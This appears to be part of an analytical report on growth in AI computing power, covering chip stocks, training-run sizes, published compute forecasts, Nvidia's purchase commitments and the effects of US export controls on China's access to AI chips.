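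The match is partly luck, because the first rate covers the period since 2024 and the second the period since 2023, and performance per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024. From then until the end of 2025, it grew by 78% a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.78 gives spending growth of 1.4-fold, which is clearly too low. The discrepancy arises mostly because the price series counts the B300 at its 4-bit speed and the sales series counts it at its 8-bit speed. With 8-bit speeds in both, performance per dollar grew by 56% a year, which gives spending growth of 1.6-fold.

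Growth in the compute used for training runs can likewise be split into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. If compute rose 5-fold a year, compute per dollar rose about 1.4-fold a year.

### The share constraint

A training run can't grow faster than the world's chip stock forever. If the largest run grows 5-fold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, the run's share of the stock doubles every year. After *n* years, a starting share of 1% has become

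1% × (5 ÷ 2.5)ⁿ,

which reaches 100% after 6.6 years.

The actual starting share was a little lower. Chip makers had sold about 6.9 million H100e by the end of 2024, enough to do about 9 × 10²⁸ operations in a year at 40% utilisation. Training Grok 4 took about 0.6% of that. The practical ceiling is also far below 100%. A developer that controls 15% of the world's computing power and uses a third of it on one model for a whole year uses 5% of the total. If the largest run's share doubles every year, it grows from 0.6% to 5% in about three years, or by 2028.

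Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to whole companies in May 2026. It estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, continued fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

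### How published forecasts use these inputs

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started from money. Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the economy, and estimated the necessary computation partly from the human brain. She assumed that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years. Her median date for such a system was around 2050. Her first two assumptions give

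4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar × $1 billion = 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025,

and about 9 × 10²⁷ in 2030.

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined physical limits on AI training: electricity, chip production, training data and the delays inside very large clusters. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest limit. Reaching that size requires growth of about 4-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same 10,000-fold increase as its trend and adds that chip production could support a 100,000-fold increase if investment continues. Epoch AI's later study *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

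A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need 58 million H100s for 100 days, almost three times the number of H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the end of 2025. But if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 2 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and the run would need only 3% of them.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, extrapolated from the growth of the largest existing systems. The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and a power demand of 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues projected that if computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year and power demand kept doubling every year, the leading system of 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

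AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI development, includes a detailed forecast of chip supply. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The annual growth of 2.25-fold is the product of 1.35 for more efficient chips and 1.65 for more silicon, whose supply is limited by advanced packaging and HBM. Dean also expected the leading company's share of computing power to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its total would grow 3.4-fold a year.

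The most useful forecast for 2026 is Epoch AI's May article, because it connects world supply with the needs of individual developers. Epoch expected the world's stock of computing power to roughly triple again in 2026, and that of OpenAI and Anthropic to quadruple. It based its forecast partly on outside forecasts that the two companies would each have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of the year.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is more pessimistic about the years after that. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer to learn whether they pay off:

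| Main constraint | Developer's investment in computing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Buying GPUs | $30 million–1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On this view, each tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year of delay, so a cluster worth $1 trillion would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. The size of the effect is a guess. The same article later uses eight months as its normal estimate and describes four months as plausible.

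### How the forecasts have fared

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast value | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Largest run in 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Largest run in mid-2025, at 4-fold growth from GPT-4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Pilz and colleagues (2025) | Largest system, late November 2026 | 0.9 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| Dean (2025) | World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million H100e |
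| Dean (2025) | World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 50 million H100e |
| Dean (2025) | OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.7 million H100e |
| Epoch AI (May 2026) | Annual growth of world stock | about 3-fold in 2026 | 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 |

Some of these values were calculated from the forecasts' growth rates and do not appear in the original forecasts. The 50 million for the end of 2026 is itself a projection that assumes sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

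Dean's forecast of the stock at the end of 2025 was only 10% too low because two errors partly cancelled out. He put the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million H100e, while Epoch AI's later sales data give 6.9 million. He then expected 2.1-fold growth in 2025, but the stock grew 2.9-fold. He also expected Rubin to do 6 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, while Nvidia's specifications list 4 × 10¹⁵. Supply grew faster than he forecast partly because companies spent more. He put all AI data-centre spending in 2026 at $600 billion, but the 14 largest listed operators alone were on course to spend close to $750 billion.

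Cotra's accurate value for 2025 is weak evidence for her method, because her model has growth slowing to 1.9-fold a year from then on. Her projection for 2026 is about 7 × 10²⁶ operations and Epoch AI's is about 2 × 10²⁷, a gap that grows to a factor of about 20 by 2030. No known training run has reached even the lower 2026 figure. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so larger runs may exist, but the public record since mid-2025 provides no evidence for Epoch AI's faster projection.

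The slowdown from longer lead times hasn't appeared in spending. Epoch AI based its forecast on OpenAI's computing budget growing 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI then planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

### Orders, factories, power and share prices

Nvidia's purchase commitments are the most concrete sign of what chip makers expect to sell. They rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia expects to pay $69 billion of the October total by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following financial year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later.

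If Nvidia meets its target for the current quarter, its revenue for this financial year will be roughly $420 billion. It expects 75% growth next year, which would bring revenue to about $735 billion. At its forecast gross margin of 72–73%, producing those goods would cost $198–206 billion, a range that includes the $203 billion it has committed for that year.

Because both numbers come from the same plan, their agreement shows that Nvidia is backing its forecast with money, not that the forecast is right. The contracts oblige Nvidia to buy parts, but nobody has to buy its chips under them. Nvidia also supports some of the demand itself, with $105 billion in credit support for an Ohio campus that will serve OpenAI.

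The commitments are also hard to convert into chips. Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, and memory has become much more expensive. If revenue grows by 75% and performance per dollar by 30–49%, the computing power sold grows 2.3- to 2.6-fold. If higher prices keep performance per dollar flat, it grows only 1.75-fold.

Factory capacity limits how quickly spending can increase chip production. The largest AI chip designers use little of the world's advanced logic capacity, so they can still take more of it from makers of phones and laptops. But they already use most of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so further growth requires new plants, or chips that use packaging and memory more efficiently. Dean expected packaging and HBM output to grow 1.65-fold a year, after allowing for harder manufacturing.

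Rubin relaxes the memory limit considerably at 8 bits. A B300 has 114 gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent, while a Rubin has 33, so the same HBM production supports about 3.5 times as much 8-bit computing power. At 16 bits, Rubin has 72 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, so a developer who trains in that format gains much less.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4–16 gigawatts of electricity and finds that runs of about 10 gigawatts will likely be possible, so the upper part of the range is not assured. The estimate also depends on chip efficiency. A 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would take 81 gigawatts with H100s, which came out in 2022. It would take about 8 gigawatts if efficiency rose 40% a year from 2022 to 2029, but about 50 at Rubin's actual 16-bit efficiency. The forecast therefore assumes shorter number formats,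 much better chips or longer runs.

Construction plans provide a nearer-term check on forecasts. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, the site could do 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations with 16-bit numbers, provided its chips are as fast at 16 bits as the H100e figure implies. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations by then, while fourfold growth would bring it to 1.6 × 10²⁸. A somewhat longer run at Hyperion could reach the fourfold figure but not the fivefold one.

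Share prices suggest the opposite. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reports that the market fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Jensen Huang at Nvidia. Falling share prices matter because the largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on data centres and equipment, so faster growth depends on loans and investors.

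But a fall in share prices affects the chip series slowly. Nvidia raised its growth forecast from about 70% to 75% while share prices were falling, and buyers have already ordered many of the chips for 2027. Even if purchases stopped growing, the stock would keep rising for years. If companies kept buying 10 million H100e a quarter, roughly the rate that current trends imply for late 2026, the stock would grow from 50 million to 90 million in 2027 and to 130 million in 2028. Annual growth would drop from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold and then to 1.4-fold. The fall in share prices is therefore a reason to lower estimates for 2028 and later more than those for 2027.

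### How developers divide their chips

Even a perfect forecast of a developer's chips would not determine the size of its next training run, because the same chips also run experiments and serve users. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with $2 billion going to serving users and $5 billion to research and development. The final training runs of released models accounted for less than half of the $5 billion. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites another estimate that 44% of OpenAI's computing power goes to serving users.

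OpenAI faced this trade-off with GPT-5. Continuing the compute growth of earlier GPT releases would have required about 10²⁷ operations, or 290,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the beginning of 2025. He said that using half or more of them for one run would have been "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. GPT-5 instead used less compute than GPT-4.5 for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

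By the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e. A 100-day training run for one model would reach 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations if it used a quarter of them, or 3 × 10²⁶ if it used 5%. Both shares are plausible, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of five even if the chip count is exact.

Anthropic has disclosed that 6% of the computing power it used for research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The figure doesn't show how much went to final training runs and how much to experiments.

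For a leading company in 2027, Dean projected that 35% of computing power would go to experiments, 20% each to generating training data, training runs and serving users, and about 6% to running AI systems that do research. These shares depend on the scenario's assumption that AI takes over most research. According to Miller (2026) in *The Future of AI*, Epoch AI instead expects that by 2030 running models will take more computing power than developing them. Under that forecast, training compute would eventually grow more slowly than developers' total computing power. But Epoch AI thinks developers could keep increasing training compute 5-fold a year for one or two years, faster than their total computing power grows, by moving chips from other work.

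### When better algorithms replace more operations

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that outside estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many had used considerably less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

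A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 100 days on 29,000 H100s. Those chips are about 2% of the 1.19 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The run would also use only five times GPT-4's training compute, although the Claude models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4.

Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities. Forecasters often express this with

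effective compute = operations × algorithmic efficiency.

If new methods make training three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ operations achieves what once took 3 × 10²⁶. Kaplan argues that even a developer under no restraint might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run.

Outside evidence partly supports him. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause and suspected that AI's own contribution to research was the main reason. The finding may hold only for well-specified tasks that a computer can grade.

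Models can improve without more pretraining and still use more compute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. 机器之心 attributes such jumps to large-scale reinforcement learning, which also uses chips. Pretraining once made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, and counts that leave out later stages or the generation of training data now understate the total by more.

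McCandlish has clarified that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of training compute, points out that the figure applies to "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more. He nevertheless halved his estimate for the Opus 4 models, from the work of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. The disclosure also makes the 5-fold growth trend less reliable. Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models since early 2025, so extending the trend to 2026 means relying on the kind of outside estimate that Kaplan considers too high.

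Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, to generate training data, and to run reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, AI agents do part of this research. Infobae reports that more than 30,000 agents worked at the same time on the company's internal platform, and that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026. A company with more chips can run more agents and test more ideas, even if its final training runs stay small.

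Large runs also remain worthwhile as algorithms become more efficient, since a developer can use the same methods in a run with ten times as many operations. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks for safety work. Nesov expects that run to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, at least 15 times as many as most of the 2026 Claude models took. Before the disclosure, he had expected 6 × 10²⁷ operations at 8 bits.

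## Studies of export controls: what the chip series show about their effects

US export controls have changed which AI chips China buys and where its developers train and run their models. China's loss of computing power is harder to estimate because it depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Simple benchmarks suggest that China acquired 0.6–1.7 million fewer H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2024 and 2025 than it otherwise might have, while its companies rented perhaps 0.5–1 million abroad.

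### The rules and their thresholds

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The A100 and H100 met both conditions, with TPPs of 4,992 and 15,832. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which had the same TPPs but links of only 400 GB/s. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, argues that errors in the rule's specifications left these two chips unrestricted, and that the chips made DeepSeek's rise possible.

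BIS (2023) revised the test a year later. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, performance density replaced link speed:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres.

Without a density test, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several small ones. The new rule restricted every data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H100 and the H20 have the same die area, 814 square millimetres:

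- H100: TPP 1,979 × 8 = 15,832; density 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4
- H20: TPP 296 × 8 = 2,368; density 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

For a lower band of chips, exporters had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in advance. That band began at a TPP of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20's TPP was 1.3% below 2,400 and its density was 9% below 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it freely.

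In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence because of its memory and link bandwidth, even though its TPP was low.

The January 2026 rule loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume it would deny applications to export advanced chips to China. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies easily, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, barely qualifies, and the B200 exceeds both limits.

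The exporter must certify that it will ship no more than half as many units to China as to US customers, and that no US order will be delayed. An independent US laboratory must also test the chips. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' data centres outside China.

The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. Sites that share workloads count as one data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can also cover chips already installed if the operator later rents them to Chinese companies.

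Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list.

The rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule would have capped imports by each country in a large middle group at 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Chips below the performance threshold, such as the H20, would not have counted toward the cap.

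The legal basis of the new rule is open to dispute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it the power to regulate it. The House passed a revised version, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes resistance from industry and foreign governments. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks.

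### Chips made for China

Sales data show how Nvidia adapted its products after each rule. ChinaTalk draws on Epoch AI's estimates for these figures, and the one for the A100 is the least certain:

| Period of legal sales | Chip | Units sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
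| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

The first rule hardly limited the computing power that China could buy. From the fourth quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023, Nvidia sold 155,000 H100e of A800s and H800s there, 2.5 times as much as in the previous two years. That was about 18% of the roughly 860,000 H100e that Nvidia and Google sold worldwide in the same period.

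The second rule had a much larger effect. Chip makers sold 5.3 million H100e worldwide in 2024, so even if Nvidia had delivered all the H20s that year, they would have made up only 4% of the total. The number of chips rose sixfold between the two periods, but their combined computing power rose by less than half.

Measured by memory bandwidth instead, the 1.5 million H20s equal 1.8 million H100s, because the H20 reads from memory faster than the H100. The October 2023 rule therefore restricted training much more than it restricted running finished models.

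Legal sales fell sharply after April 2025. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July and that the company sold none of the chips in China. Nvidia announced in July that the US government would grant licences again, but H20 revenue was only about $50 million in the quarter to October.

### China's computing power by channel

ChinaTalk's estimate from April 2026 covers four channels:

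| Channel | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei made 78% of the Chinese total. The next largest makers were Alibaba, with about 70,000 H100e, and Cambricon, with 44,000. Huawei's figure includes chips whose dies TSMC made in violation of US controls. Heim estimates that those dies could provide as much computing power as about 1 million H100s, which is more than the total in the Chinese-made row. Much of what counts as domestic production therefore depended on a foreign factory.

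Rented capacity is the least certain part. ChinaTalk added up the known clusters that Chinese companies use abroad, mostly in South-East Asia, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered clusters. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is what remains after subtracting US laboratories' use, and the lower figure is more likely, according to the analysis.

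ChinaTalk's newer model, in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, suggests that the April figure for rented chips was too high. It puts rented capacity in large clusters at about 1.2 million H100e in November 2026, but the sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably serve Chinese tenants had added 0.7 million since January. If all of that added capacity went to Chinese companies, they rented only about 0.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, half the April estimate.

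The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects the capacity Chinese companies rent to rise from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027, and China's total capacity to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Renting would supply 43% of the increase in the total. IFP made this projection before the November rule, so it is also an estimate of what Chinese companies would rent without that rule.

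An official Chinese figure allows a rough check on estimates of the chips in the country. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier. It doesn't give the number format, but the total would be about 2.6 million H100e with 16-bit numbers or about 1.3 million with 8-bit numbers. Only the 16-bit total fits well with ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million in China at the end of 2025.

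China's official total grew 2.5-fold in a year, while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold. If the Chinese figure is accurate, the controls kept China's share low that year but did not reduce it much further.

ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate adds little confidence. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI services and training need an installed base of about 558,000 H100e, and reaches 2.8 million only by assuming that 20% of the whole fleet is working at any moment. If 30% were working, the total would be 1.9 million.

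### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, a large site that uses Chinese chips, has a capacity of 81,000 H100e. On 6 November, Epoch AI put this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest US site. By late November, Colossus 2 had grown to 1.48 million H100e, which lowers the share to 5.5%.

Epoch AI used the same satellite method as for US sites, measuring the cooling equipment of four buildings, three in operation, to calculate a capacity of 286 megawatts. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two checks on that figure. The substation can supply 304 megawatts, and the backup generators 230. Epoch AI then used Huawei's sales, with a delay for installation, to estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

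Electricity clearly does not limit the Horinger site, which has 170 megawatts of IT power in operation. It has 476 H100e per megawatt, compared with almost 1,200 at Colossus 2, so its chips need 2.5 times as much power for the same computing. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, and a sister site at Wuhu may reach 151,000 in December 2027.

The comparison is a weaker measure of each country's total computing power, because a country whose largest site is small can still own many chips. Horinger's 910Cs are only about 16% of those Huawei had made by the end of 2025, and Blablová and Rahman describe China's chips as scattered across dozens of developers. The gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 also reflects how much SpaceXAI spent on Colossus 2, which US export rules did not determine.

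### From a gap to an effect

A gap between two countries becomes evidence of an effect only in comparison with a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the controls:

effect = computing power China would have acquired − computing power it did acquire.

China acquired about 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, if nearly all the smuggled and Chinese-made chips date from those years. Worldwide sales in the same period were about 18.4 million. Two benchmarks for the missing term give quite different results:

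| Basis | China's share | Computing power in 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world sales under the first rule | 18% | 3.3 million H100e |
| Share of cloud companies' investment | 12% | 2.2 million H100e |
| Acquired in fact | 9% | 1.6 million H100e |

The first benchmark may be too high because Chinese companies had reason to stock up before the rules tightened. The second uses Goldman Sachs's projections for 2026, which are $102 billion for the main Chinese companies and $764 billion for their US counterparts (cited in Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026). This benchmark may be too low because companies that can't buy chips also invest less in data centres.

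On the second benchmark, a lack of money explains most of the gap, because China would have acquired only about an eighth of the world's new computing power even without controls. Counting the 0.5–1 million H100e that Chinese companies rented would bring China's total close to that benchmark or slightly above it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that both US controls and limited capital hold Chinese laboratories back.

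Beijing's own limits complicate the calculation for later years. A Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews reports that US licences for the H200 required Chinese buyers to use the chip inside China, while Beijing told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for their operations abroad. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites Reuters' sources, who say Beijing has also told new state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic chips. When an H200 is waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, US policy isn't the immediate reason it is missing from Chinese data centres.

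Beijing might have set looser limits if the United States had never restricted chips, so those limits may partly be an indirect effect of US policy. No one has published a reliable way to separate the effects of the two countries' policies.

ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned all the applications without a decision. Beijing's import limits did not apply to those chips, so this is the best evidence of demand that US policy alone blocked. The companies may have asked for more than they would have bought, but even half that number would be a large loss compared with everything China acquired in two years.

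### Published counterfactuals and their assumptions

The US think tank CFR estimated that if the United States loosened its controls and exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The arithmetic is plausible, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 880,000 H100e in 2026. But the estimate assumes that both governments allow the sales, and Nvidia's revenue suggests that it had sold only about 89,000 H200s by late October.

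ChinaTalk's November model estimates how much later Chinese companies will reach a given level of computing power because of the rental rule. It includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because developers need large clusters to train leading models. Rented chips make up about a third of China's computing power in such clusters, compared with a fifth of its total.

If computing power grows *g*-fold a year and a rule removes a share *s*, the delay in years is

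log(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ log *g*.

Removing a third of capacity causes a delay of about seven and a half months if capacity grows 1.9-fold a year, the rate in IFP's projection. The delay is longer in ChinaTalk's model, at a little more than a month by the end of 2028 for every 10% of rented capacity that the rule stops. This may be partly because rented capacity would otherwise have grown faster than the rest.

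The result depends most on how much rented capacity the rule stops. ChinaTalk breaks this into the rule's scope, the share of applications that BIS approves, and evasion. If the rule covers 95% of rented capacity, BIS approves licences for 20% of that, and a quarter of the remainder continues through intermediaries, the rule stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 57%, of rented capacity. That corresponds to roughly the six-month delay in the article's title. If BIS instead approves 60% and half of the rest evades the rule, the rule stops only 19%, for a delay of about two months.

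The rule requires no licence for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos, and this exemption could weaken it further. The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, which runs such a system. BIS will have to decide how to verify what the chips are used for.

According to Heffernan's summary, IFP finds that a 16-fold US advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months in model quality, but that Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Better algorithms could also explain part of it, as could rented or smuggled chips if the 16-fold figure omits some of them.

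The 16-fold figure is also easy to misread. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies it to all AI computing power, but Epoch AI's import data give a ratio of only about 7 to 1 for the computing power added since 2022.

### Do the controls hold back Chinese training?

China has enough chips for a large training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days, would use 1.6% of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. A run as large as Grok 4's, the largest known, would use about 8%. Horinger alone could finish the smaller run in about five weeks at 40% utilisation, or ten weeks at 20%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly argues that China already has enough computing power for leading models and can connect more chips because energy there is cheap.

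ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that rival Chinese companies would have to pool their chips more than any US laboratory does. Heim makes a related point by comparing chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or serve a large market. By this argument, the controls mainly limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many users they can serve, so comparing only the best models would miss much of the effect.

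Evidence of scarcity supports Heim's view. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company couldn't meet demand in China and so had no plan to expand fully abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. But buyers everywhere faced shortages in 2026, so scarcity alone doesn't measure the effect of the controls.

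Chinese developers have also kept using US chips despite the cost and the legal risk. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. ChinaTalk cites a newer analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who sees signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented those chips or bought them from smugglers.

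This pattern may be changing. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Training a model of that size doesn't require the largest clusters, but if the claim is true, it would show that Chinese chips can sustain serious training.

### Do they speed up Chinese chipmaking?

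Restrictions on Nvidia gave Chinese chip designers a protected market. SoylentNews reports that the research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, aims to increase its advanced capacity fivefold in two years. Strong demand has raised the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR by about 20%. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a plan to spend $295 billion on data centres with mostly domestic chips.

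Some of China's effort to build its own chip industry would have happened without export controls. The Chinese government named AI hardware as a weakness in 2017, five years before the first controls, and has subsidised chipmaking heavily since then. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes part of that support as wasteful.

US policy also works against Chinese chipmakers, because it restricts the equipment and memory they need. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies work, compared with 90% at TSMC. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC needs three for a similar process. Huawei's order book therefore reflects the extra demand created by restrictions on chip sales, but not the limits that restrictions on equipment and memory place on its production.

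Huawei's AI chip production is growing, but so far it is not catching up. Epoch AI's counts for 2025 add up to Ascend chips equivalent to about 530,000 H100s. Its estimate for 2026 is 880,000, a 1.7-fold increase, whereas world sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year. IFP's estimate for Huawei, given in Feith's article for the Hudson Institute, is much lower, at 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate corresponds to about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than twice the top of IFP's range, but both organisations put Huawei far behind Nvidia.

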